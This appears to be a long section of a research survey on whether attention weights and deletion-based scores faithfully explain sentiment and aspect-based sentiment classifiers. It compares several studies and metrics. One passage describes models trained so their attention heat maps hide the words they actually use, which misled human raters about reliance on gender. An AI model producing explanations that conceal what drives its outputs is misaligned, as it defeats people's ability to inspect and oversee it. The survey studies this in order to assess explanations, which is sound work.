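For any linear classifier with parameters $w$ and $b$, the weights can be taken outside the score, because they add up to one:

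$$z = w^\top r + b = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t\,(w^\top h_t + b)$$

The score is therefore a weighted average of the scores of the individual states, so no choice of weights can move it below the lowest or above the highest of them. With the states in the table, the confidence always stays between 0.953 and 0.964. Deleting the word "dreadful" from the sentence, however, could easily flip the label, because the LSTM would then compute different states for the remaining words.

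### Correlation with other importance scores

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights give different predictions. They mostly used bidirectional LSTMs with attention. Two of their datasets give each text a single sentiment label. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is closer to ABSA data because it consists of single sentences from film reviews, averaging 19 tokens, while the IMDB dataset has whole film reviews averaging 179 tokens.

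They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same words pair by pair. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. These are the average values, with negative texts first and positive texts second.

| Comparison | SST | IMDB |
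|---|---|---|
| LSTM model: attention and gradient scores | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.37 |
| LSTM model: attention and leave-one-out scores | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Model without an LSTM: attention and gradient scores | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.66 |

The model without an LSTM processes each word separately before attention, so each word's vector contains no information from other words. We would expect the much higher agreement in the last row if the LSTM's mixing of words were the main problem.

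Jain and Wallace acknowledge a weakness of Kendall's τ, which is that it counts every pair of words, including unimportant ones like "the" and "was", whose relative ranking means little. But this noise should lower the values in every row, and the last row is high. Gradient and leave-one-out scores also agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

Attention might still agree with the other scores on the top few words, which are all that most readers take from a heat map. Jain and Wallace do not rule this out, and some later experiments on sentiment models address it by comparing attention with the single most influential word. Jain and Wallace also admit that there is no objective threshold for how high the correlation should be.

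### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights randomly across positions 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts this change was close to zero, even when one word had originally had a large weight. One such review ends by calling a film "a waste of time". The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on "waste", and shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by only 0.006.

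They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69, its maximum, when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the divergence came close to this maximum. In the film review, the attention moved from "waste" to "was" and the output remained at 0.01.

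A limit of 0.01 is fairly loose when the model is this confident, since the probability of a positive label could double from 0.01 to 0.02 and still count as unchanged. The predicted label would stay the same, though, and heat maps normally accompany the label.

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the words with high attention weights is misleading. Their conclusion seems right, but their reason is doubtful because the LSTM may have carried the sentiment of "waste" into the state at "was", so "waste" could be responsible under both sets of weights.

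The results varied by task. For hospital notes, changing the weights did change the output for patients whom the model had classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such notes are decisive.

### Setting weights to zero until the label changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Three of their four datasets are reviews with ratings, from IMDB (ten possible ratings), Amazon (five) and Yelp (five). Their main model combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and then uses attention to average the sentence vectors. They changed only the weights used in this average, so each one applied to a whole sentence.

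They first removed either the highest weight or a random one. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more, which is a point in favour of attention. But the effect was often tiny, and neither removal changed the predicted rating for 84.2% of the IMDB reviews, 87.1% of the Amazon reviews and 87.7% of the Yelp reviews. Removing the most heavily weighted sentence therefore changed the rating in at most about 16% of cases, although an average Amazon review has only four sentences.

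Part of the reason may be that reviewers repeat themselves. If three sentences all praise a blender, the model can predict the sentiment without any one of them. This repetition matters less for ABSA, where a sentence often contains only one opinion word for the aspect.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time, from the highest down, until the label changed. If attention ranks the states by importance, this should take few removals. They compared the attention order with a random order and with an order based on the output's gradient with respect to each weight. The attention order often did better than the random one. Sixteen of the models had an encoder, a part such as an LSTM that mixes information between positions before attention. In each of these, however, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In ten of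 them, the gradient order was better on more than half of the test texts.

Whichever order they used, many models kept their label until a large fraction of the weights was gone. This was especially surprising for the models that apply attention directly to hundreds of words. Among these models, labels changed late with a recurrent encoder, which passes information along the whole text. They changed much sooner with an encoder that covers only two words on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. There, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with a quite different test, based on correlations.

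### Alternative weights from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights for two reasons.

They first point out that a model's attention weights can't be set freely, because the model computes them with parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights for each text separately, so they did not show that any single model would produce those weights. An average IMDB review has 179 weights and the model outputs only one number, so it isn't surprising that some strange set of weights gives the same output.

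They also argue that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second explanation does not refute the first. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites this argument to defend showing attention over the sentences of a legal case, although it also checks how predictions change without the most heavily weighted sentences.

The second argument works better for plausibility than for faithfulness. Two explanations can both be plausible, just as two critics can have different good reasons for disliking a film. But if a model's output stays the same under almost any attention weights, the weights did not determine it, and a heat map of them does not explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept much of this, writing that if a model can produce diverse weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how the model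 gets from inputs to outputs.

"Attention is not not Explanation" tests the first argument by training an adversary, a second LSTM that learns to match the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. A setting controls how much the difference in attention counts during training. The paper also fixes an LSTM's attention weights to be equal, to see whether attention is needed at all.

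Finally, they gave attention weights from the LSTMs to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network, which cannot get the information from neighbouring words. The table shows F1 scores for the positive class. Both adversary rows use the same setting.

| Model | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 0.831 | 0.902 |
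| LSTM, equal weights | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversary | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, learns its own weights | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performs best with the ordinary LSTM's weights, while the adversary's weights barely help it. (Always answering "positive" would give an F1 of about 0.67.) Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter, and that an adversary can't easily imitate it. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary. On SST, ordinary LSTMs trained from different random starting points also ended up with similar weights.

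But the table also supports Jain and Wallace. The adversary is a single trained model, as Wiegreffe and Pinter required, and it classifies about as well as the ordinary LSTM. Its weights are very different from the ordinary LSTM's, with an average divergence of 0.62 on both datasets, out of a maximum of 0.69. So an LSTM can predict sentiment well while its attention falls on positions whose words convey little sentiment. And since an LSTM with equal weights does nearly as well on SST, the ordinary LSTM may not depend much on its weights even when they are high on the words that indicate sentiment.

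Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that SST is a borderline case, where the adversary could change its attention with almost no change in its output. On the other datasets, larger changes in attention came with larger changes in the output, and Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had made the weights look easier to change than they are. In their later article, Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against a general verdict because attention's faithfulness as an explanation varied with the task and dataset. It is not reassuring for ABSA, though, that attention mattered least on SST, a dataset of short sentiment sentences.

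### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also trained models with altered attention, but with a more specific aim. They chose a set of words that the model needed and penalised it for attending to them. Their penalty is

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{t \in I}\alpha_t\right)$$

where $I$ is the set of positions of these words and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. It is zero when the words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

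In the sentiment experiment, they added a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each SST review and penalised attention to the whole review. Since the Wikipedia sentence is unrelated to the film, a model that ignores the review can only guess. These are the results without the penalty and with the stronger of the two penalties they tried ($\lambda = 1$). For BERT, attention is averaged over its heads.

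| Model | Accuracy before | Attention on the review before | Accuracy after | Attention on the review after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on plain word vectors | 70.7% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 76.9% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 0.07% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.6% | below 0.001% |

BERT kept nearly all of its accuracy, so it must have used the review, but a heat map of these weights would show it attending only to the Wikipedia sentence. Pruthi and colleagues had also blocked the review and the Wikipedia sentence from exchanging information, so BERT could not copy the sentiment into the Wikipedia words. The other two models lost a lot of accuracy. The researchers suspect that these models are too small to predict sentiment accurately while keeping their attention weights off the review.

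On the easier task of identifying a person's gender from a biography, two small models stayed above 99% accuracy with less than 1% of their attention on the clues, which were pronouns such as "she". Pruthi and colleagues found that the LSTM passed the pronoun information to neighbouring positions before attention. When they set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, it still got over 99% of cases right. The model with plain word vectors can't pass information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned such large vectors for the pronouns that even a tiny weight was enough, and a heat map of the attention weights would not show this or the LSTM's transfer of information.

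They also tested whether such heat maps fool people. Three graduate students looked at how models that relied partly on gender predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced 0%, although the model was about as accurate and still used gender. The students rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave ordinary attention.

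The experiment shows that a model can be highly accurate and produce a convincing heat map while relying on quite different words from those the map highlights. It does not show that published heat maps are deceptive, because no ordinary ABSA model has a penalty like this.

### Aspect sentiment and the attribution network

All of these experiments used one label per text, whereas an aspect-based model can give one sentence several labels. In ASGCN, the LSTM reads the sentence without knowing the aspect, and the classifier receives only a weighted average of the LSTM states. The aspect can therefore influence the label only through the attention weights. If ASGCN labels food positive and service negative in the same sentence, giving "service" the weights for "food" would make the label for service positive too.

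The hidden states in such a sentence therefore can't all be alike, since some weightings must give a positive label and others a negative one. Shuffling the weights should change more labels on these sentences than on SST. But the highlighted words may still be the wrong ones, because the LSTM mixes information between words. The argument also fails for models that encode the aspect together with the sentence, as many BERT-based models do, because their hidden states can already differ between aspects.

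*Dynamic Multi-granularity Attribution Network for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a shuffling test on aspect sentiment, but it reports only one example. In a sentence about a film that was a "waste of time", with "movie" as the aspect, Chen and colleagues put the attention on unrelated words by hand, and the model still gave the correct label, negative. They present this as consistent with Jain and Wallace's results, but they give no numbers for it and do not repeat it on a test set. The sentence also looks like a shortened version of the film review in Jain and Wallace's paper. It has one aspect and one overall sentiment, so the example does not cover sentences whose aspects have different sentiments, where attention should matter most.

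Chen and colleagues use the example to motivate a model, DMAN, that replaces attention weights with attribution scores as its measure of which words matter. They compute the scores with a method called Integrated Gradients. It moves the input in small steps from a baseline $x'$, here all zeros, to its real value $x$, and adds up the gradients of the output $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + s\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

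DMAN then works as follows:

1. BERT encodes the sentence and the aspect. Two further self-attention blocks process the sentence, and a first classifier predicts the sentiment.
2. Integrated Gradients gives every token a score for this prediction at each block. The model keeps only the largest entries of each token's score and ignores their signs. It then mixes the result with an average over the phrase that contains the token.
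3. The model multiplies the links of the dependency tree by these scores and runs two layers of graph convolution, one for each block.
4. A second classifier combines the output of the graph layers with that of the self-attention blocks and predicts the final label.

DMAN was more accurate than all ten BERT-based models in the comparison, on all five datasets. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.14 percentage points on the 2014 restaurant reviews (one or two of the 1,120 test cases) to 1.04 points on the 2015 ones. Removing the attribution component lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points, so the scores seem to help with classification, although the gains over earlier models are small.

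These experiments do not test faithfulness. Chen and colleagues describe DMAN as interpretable on the basis of one figure, for the sentence "The price is reasonable although the service is poor". For "price", the attention scores are 0.38 for "reasonable" and 0.33 for "poor", while the attribution scores from the second block are 0.85 and 0.18. The attribution scores separate the two words much more sharply, but attention already ranked the right word first for both "price" and "service". Chen and colleagues did not mask "reasonable" to see whether the label for "price" changed.

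The scores also might not be fully faithful. They explain the first classifier's output, but the label that DMAN returns comes from the second. And because the model ignores signs, a word that pushes towards "positive" can get the same score as one that pushes towards "negative". Serrano and Smith's results give some reason to expect gradient-based scores to do better than attention, but somebody would have to check this for DMAN.

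### Attention in large language models

Attention seems no easier to interpret in larger models. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a certain word and compared the cases where it obeyed with those where it failed. Among cases where the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction got an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The paper describes attention as a signal of how information is routed, which does not directly indicate how the model uses that information. However, the reported weights are averages over all the attention heads and could hide a few heads that behave differently.

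*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) made a more drastic change, removing entire attention layers to test whether explanations of the smaller models were still faithful. It used five open language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 layers, starting with those that changed their input least. The explanations came from LIME and Kernel SHAP, not from attention weights. Both methods estimate each word's importance from the model's outputs on altered inputs.

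The researchers scored the explanations by how much the model's confidence fell when they removed the highlighted words (comprehensiveness, where higher is better) and when they kept only those words (sufficiency, where lower is better). These are some of their results for LIME on SST-2, a version of SST with positive and negative labels.

| Model | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
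|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 0.769 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16 | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.248 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0 | 0.919 | 0.354 | 0.367 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 8 | 0.913 | 0.359 | 0.328 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. Mistral became more accurate when four of its layers were removed, but its comprehensiveness fell by more than half. Llama-3 without 16 layers was no better than guessing, yet its comprehensiveness more than doubled. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning made explanations less faithful in 21 of the 30 combinations of model, sentiment dataset and explanation method. In 24 of the 30, faithfulness fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not.

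"Less faithful" oversimplifies cases like Mistral's, where comprehensiveness got worse but sufficiency got better. The researchers note that pruning tends to lower a model's overall confidence, which can reduce both scores regardless of the explanation's quality.

If a model classifies sentiment as well without a certain attention layer as with it, a heat map from that layer shows weights that the model doesn't need, at least for most of its labels. The study does not measure whether attention weights are faithful. People would probably not notice a change in faithfulness by looking at the highlights, because when four annotators marked the relevant words in a small sample of texts, the explanations matched their choices almost as well after pruning as before.

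## Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

A reader who sees "dreadful" shaded usually wants to know whether the prediction depends on that word. Changing the attention weights can't show this, but researchers can test it by deleting the word and running the whole model again, so that it computes new hidden states. The test works for any highlighted words, whether they come from attention, gradients, LIME or a dependency path, and researchers can delete graph edges in a similar way.

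### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that many later studies use. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the highlighted words and $m(x)_j$ the model's confidence in label $j$, the label it predicts for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed its words, and low sufficiency, because they are enough for the prediction. For a highlight of one word, comprehensiveness is the same as the leave-one-out score.

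Attention gives every word a weight, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. To avoid relying on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. In slightly simplified form, with $r_k$ for the highlight of length $k$ and $K$ for the set of lengths,

$$\text{average comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

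and likewise for sufficiency.

Suppose a model labels the service negative in "great food but the service was dreadful!" with a confidence of 0.95. It also receives the aspect as a separate input, so the aspect is still specified if "service" is deleted from the sentence. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Highlighted words | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
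|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| dreadful, was | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| service | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| service, the | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| the, service, was, dreadful | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

The highlight on "dreadful" does better than the one on "service" on both scores. The negative value in the last row means the model is more confident when given only those four words than when given the whole sentence, presumably because "great food" is gone.

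Now take two explanations that rank all the words. The first ranks them "dreadful", "was", "service", "the", and the second ranks them "service", "the", "was", "dreadful". Averaged over highlights of one, two and four words, the first has a comprehensiveness of 0.62 and a sufficiency of 0.02, and the second has 0.32 and 0.39. The gap in comprehensiveness shrinks from 0.45 for one-word highlights to 0.30 for the average, because the two four-word highlights are identical.

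The percentages suit long documents better than ABSA sentences. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so 1% is about eight tokens. In a sentence of eight tokens, even 10% is less than one token. If researchers round up, three of the five percentages select the same single token.

The scores also mean little without a baseline. On those film reviews, random highlights had an average comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. Attention did better than random highlights but clearly worse than LIME, although it agreed with the human rationales more than LIME did.

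### The sign of a word's effect

A word can affect a prediction strongly by counting against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, argue that a faithful explanation should get the direction of a word's effect right as well as its size. Their test takes the word $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring signs, and measures the fall in confidence when that word is gone:

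$$\Delta C = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus x^*)_j$$

If the weight of $x^*$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, the explanation fails on this text. Attention weights are always positive, so attention fails whenever deleting the top word makes the model more confident. Suppose the model puts its highest weight on "great" when it labels the service negative. Deleting "great" removes evidence against the label and might raise the confidence from 0.95 to 0.98 (these numbers are also invented). $\Delta C$ is then −0.03, and a heat map with "great" in dark red would mislead the reader about why the model chose "negative".

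Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine explanation methods and nine datasets, and averaged the results over three ways of removing a word. This table gives the percentage of failures for some of the methods. The first column of results covers LSTMs and convolutional networks with attention, and two older models that answer questions about images. The second covers two transformers.

| Explanation | Older attention models | Transformers |
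|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × length of the word's vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention combined across layers (rollout) | not tested | 43.4% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, combined across layers | not tested | 21.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |

Every method failed sometimes. Raw attention failed in nearly a third of cases in the older models and was hardly better than random weights in the transformers. However, both transformers answered questions about images, so their figures may not hold for a BERT model that reads restaurant reviews.

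Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to attention's lack of a sign, but their comparison on Yelp reviews suggests that this is only part of it. Raw attention failed on 31% of these reviews, attention multiplied by its gradient on 2%, and a version using the absolute value of the gradient on 15%. The absolute-value version is always positive too, so it can't indicate direction, and it must have halved the failures by putting a different word first. Raw attention therefore also seems to pick the wrong word fairly often.

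For a one-word attention highlight, failing this test is the same as having negative comprehensiveness. The failure doesn't show in the usual averages because they include many other words, most of which do support the label. Liu and colleagues found that texts with many failures had nearly the same average comprehensiveness and sufficiency as texts with few. One weakness of their test is that it counts a rise in confidence of 0.001 as much as a rise of 0.5.

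The sign of a deletion's effect matters more than usual in ABSA, because a sentence with two aspects often contains a strong opinion word about the other aspect, and a model may use that word as evidence against the right label.

### Sentences unlike the training data

Deleting "dreadful" leaves "great food but the service was!", and keeping only "dreadful" leaves a single word. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, because a model trained on complete reviews was trained on few inputs like them. The main objection to deletion tests is that the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing word carried little information.

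An experiment with photographs shows how large the effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. The accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new classifier on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the labels was still in the damaged images, but the first classifier couldn't use it.

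Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for any one trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall in confidence. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on inputs unlike that data, its behaviour depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers from which training started.

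They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. They test a word by replacing it with the mask token, BERT's placeholder for a missing word. This training included no lone mask tokens, so the model's prediction for one is close to arbitrary. Suppose two such models both give "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the lone mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.10. The comprehensiveness of "dreadful" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.85 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

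The way words are removed also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed random words from test sentences in five ways and compared the accuracy that remained. Because they removed the same words each time, they attributed any difference to how much the altered sentences differed from what the model was trained on. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked all attention to them. Deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse on the film-review sentences of SST-2, and replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse. A comprehensiveness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies how the words were removed.

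When a text came with a question about it, Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question. The equivalent in ABSA would be to keep the aspect words in the sentence. Many ABSA models use an aspect word, such as "service", to identify which aspect's sentiment to predict, so deleting it changes the question as well as the evidence.

### Training on masked text

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete sentences. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. The model learns which label is likely given the remaining words, so a fall in confidence should mostly reflect lost evidence rather than unfamiliar input. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete text rose by up to 22.9 points.

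Hase and colleagues searched for highlights by trying many at random and keeping the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, the highlights they found had an average comprehensiveness of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 in models trained on masked text. (A point is 0.01 of confidence.) They think good scores are easier to find in ordinary models because some odd fragments push the confidence close to 0 or 1. Much of a high score may come from the model's reaction to odd input.

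The same random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If random search can find highlights with excellent scores, a method designed to optimise a score will do well on it almost by definition, so comparing that method with attention on that score is not very informative.

This remedy has to be in place before training. It allows a fair test of a new model, but we can't use it to check whether a heat map from an existing ABSA model was faithful, because training on masked text produces a different model.

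Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), goes further. It tests an explanation method as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an explanation for every training and test example.
2. Remove the most highly ranked part of each example, say the top 10%.
3. Train new models from scratch on what is left and measure their accuracy on the reduced test set.
4. Repeat for larger parts, and compare with the removal of random parts.

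If accuracy falls faster than with random removal, the method passes. Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

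*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) applies a version of ROAR to text, using RoBERTa, a transformer, and an LSTM with attention. The test is practical for models of this size, but not for slow explanation methods like SHAP, which would have to run on every training example. ROAR also rates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a single heat map in a case study is faithful.

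### What retraining measures

The retrained models in ROAR can use different words from the original model. Suppose an ABSA model has learned a shortcut and labels the service negative mainly because of "but", so that a highlight on "but" is faithful. If we delete "but" from every review and retrain, the new model will learn from words like "dreadful" instead and do about as well as before, so the faithful highlight gets a bad score. Highlighting "dreadful" would get a good score because removing the opinion words makes the task harder, even though the original model hardly used them.

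Retraining therefore measures how much information about the label the highlighted words contain. Hooker and colleagues concede that they evaluate a different model from the one they set out to explain, but they argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible if the model uses most of the available evidence, but we often want to find out whether it does. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, makes a sharper distinction, saying that deletion without retraining concerns a particular model, while ROAR indicates more about the key features of the dataset.

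Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an explanation can gain on this score while losing all its information about the model. In their example, the input is two coin flips and the label is the result of the first. The explanation names the first coin for half of the models and the second coin for the other half. When it names the second coin, removing that coin leaves the label readable. If every explanation is edited to name the first coin, retrained models can only guess the label, which is the best possible score, but the explanation is now the same for every model. The equivalent for reviews would be to highlight every word that appears in a sentiment dictionary without looking at the model.

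They found signs of the same problem in real images. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the model, yet one simple kind of smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. On photographs of birds, retrained models were 71.0% accurate after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28.2% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed, although neither choice of pixels depends on the model. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in text, but a highlight over a whole phrase might have a similar advantage over scattered words.

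A retrained model can also learn from the gaps that deletion leaves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of missing pixels are an extra cue. With text, if an explanation method tends to mark two words in negative sentences ("not good") and one in positive sentences ("good"), the model can infer the label from the number of masks.

### Redundant words and words that work together

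Deleting one word at a time gives misleading results when the effects of words depend on each other. In "the waiter was slow and rude", either adjective is enough for a negative label. In "the waiter was not friendly", the negative label depends on both "not" and "friendly". We use invented confidence values here, with 0.95 for "negative" on each full sentence.

| Pair | Without the first word | Without the second | Without both | Only the first | Only the second | Only both |
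|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, rude | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| not, friendly | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The leave-one-out scores for "slow" and "rude" are 0.02 and 0.03, so neither word seems to matter, but deleting both lowers the confidence by 0.65. An attention map that shades both words would look unfaithful next to the leave-one-out scores, even though the scores are at fault. Words that work together cause the opposite problem. Deleting "not" lowers the confidence by 0.90 and deleting "friendly" lowers it by 0.55, which adds up to more than the model's original confidence. For these words, keeping one word at a time understates their importance.

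*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the same two patterns in credit decisions. If a short credit history and heavy borrowing raise an applicant's risk score only together, correcting either one removes the whole effect. If either one alone is enough for the penalty, correcting just one changes nothing.

Deleting the whole highlight at once solves the problem with "slow" and "rude", provided the highlight includes both. It only partly solves the problem with "not friendly". Removing both words lowers the confidence by 0.60, which is less than removing "not" alone, because "the waiter was friendly" is strong evidence for the opposite label, while "the waiter was" isn't evidence for either. "Not" alone therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness, even though the pair is the better explanation. The pair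 correctly scores higher on sufficiency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that score pairs of words or phrases, which can represent such interactions. A dependency edge between "not" and "friendly" is a highlight of this kind.

### What a sufficiency score depends on

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, question the usual reading of sufficiency as a measure of how informative the highlighted words are. They computed it for human rationales in six datasets, using four small language models. For one film review, the model was more confident of a positive label when given only the rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", than when given the full sentence, because the other words counted against that label.

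Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mainly captures the effect of the words outside the highlight. For the same rationales, BERT's scores were positive overall, while those of the newer ModernBERT were negative. They also found no reliable relation between low scores and larger gains from training on the rationales, although one might expect such a relation if a low score meant that a rationale was informative.

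This matters a lot for sentences with mixed opinions. The words outside the highlight for service include "great food", which may lower the model's confidence in "negative". Deleting them can raise that confidence and make almost any highlight that contains "dreadful" look excellent. A model that ignored "great food" would not become more confident after the deletion. Comparing sufficiency between the two models would then favour explanations of the one that lets the opinion about food affect its prediction for service.

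### Why the criteria disagree

Different faithfulness scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when the model and the way of deleting words stay the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small example. A model with four input features gives the full input a score of 20. Three explanations each assign importance to the features, and the top two features in each explanation count as its highlight. The third criterion in the table, infidelity, uses the importance values to predict how far the model's score will fall when one feature is removed, and averages the squared errors.

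| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations ranks first on one criterion. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria because the features interact. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the model's score by 12 points, more than removing any other feature, but keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of just 1.

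Shanklin and colleagues don't think one of these criteria must be the correct one, because an explanation is accurate only relative to some claim about the model, and a highlight doesn't specify that claim. Shading "dreadful" could mean that the model would not have predicted "negative" without this word, or that this word alone would have been enough. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. A list of numbers could also be a prediction of each deletion's effect, which infidelity tests. This view seems right, but a score is still flawed if it fails to measure the claim it is supposed to test, as can happen with out-of-distribution inputs.

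Faithfulness measures also disagree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, compared how several measures rank explanation methods. One measure correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while infidelity and one other measure did not correlate with the rest.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked large language models to label a text, quote the words that served as evidence and write an explanation. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the text was in Hindi, the quoted evidence was less necessary but more sufficient for Qwen2.5-7B's label if the explanation had to be in English instead of Hindi. Removing the evidence changed the label in 46.1% of cases, down from 71.9%, while keeping only the evidence preserved it in 38.7%, up from 25.3%.

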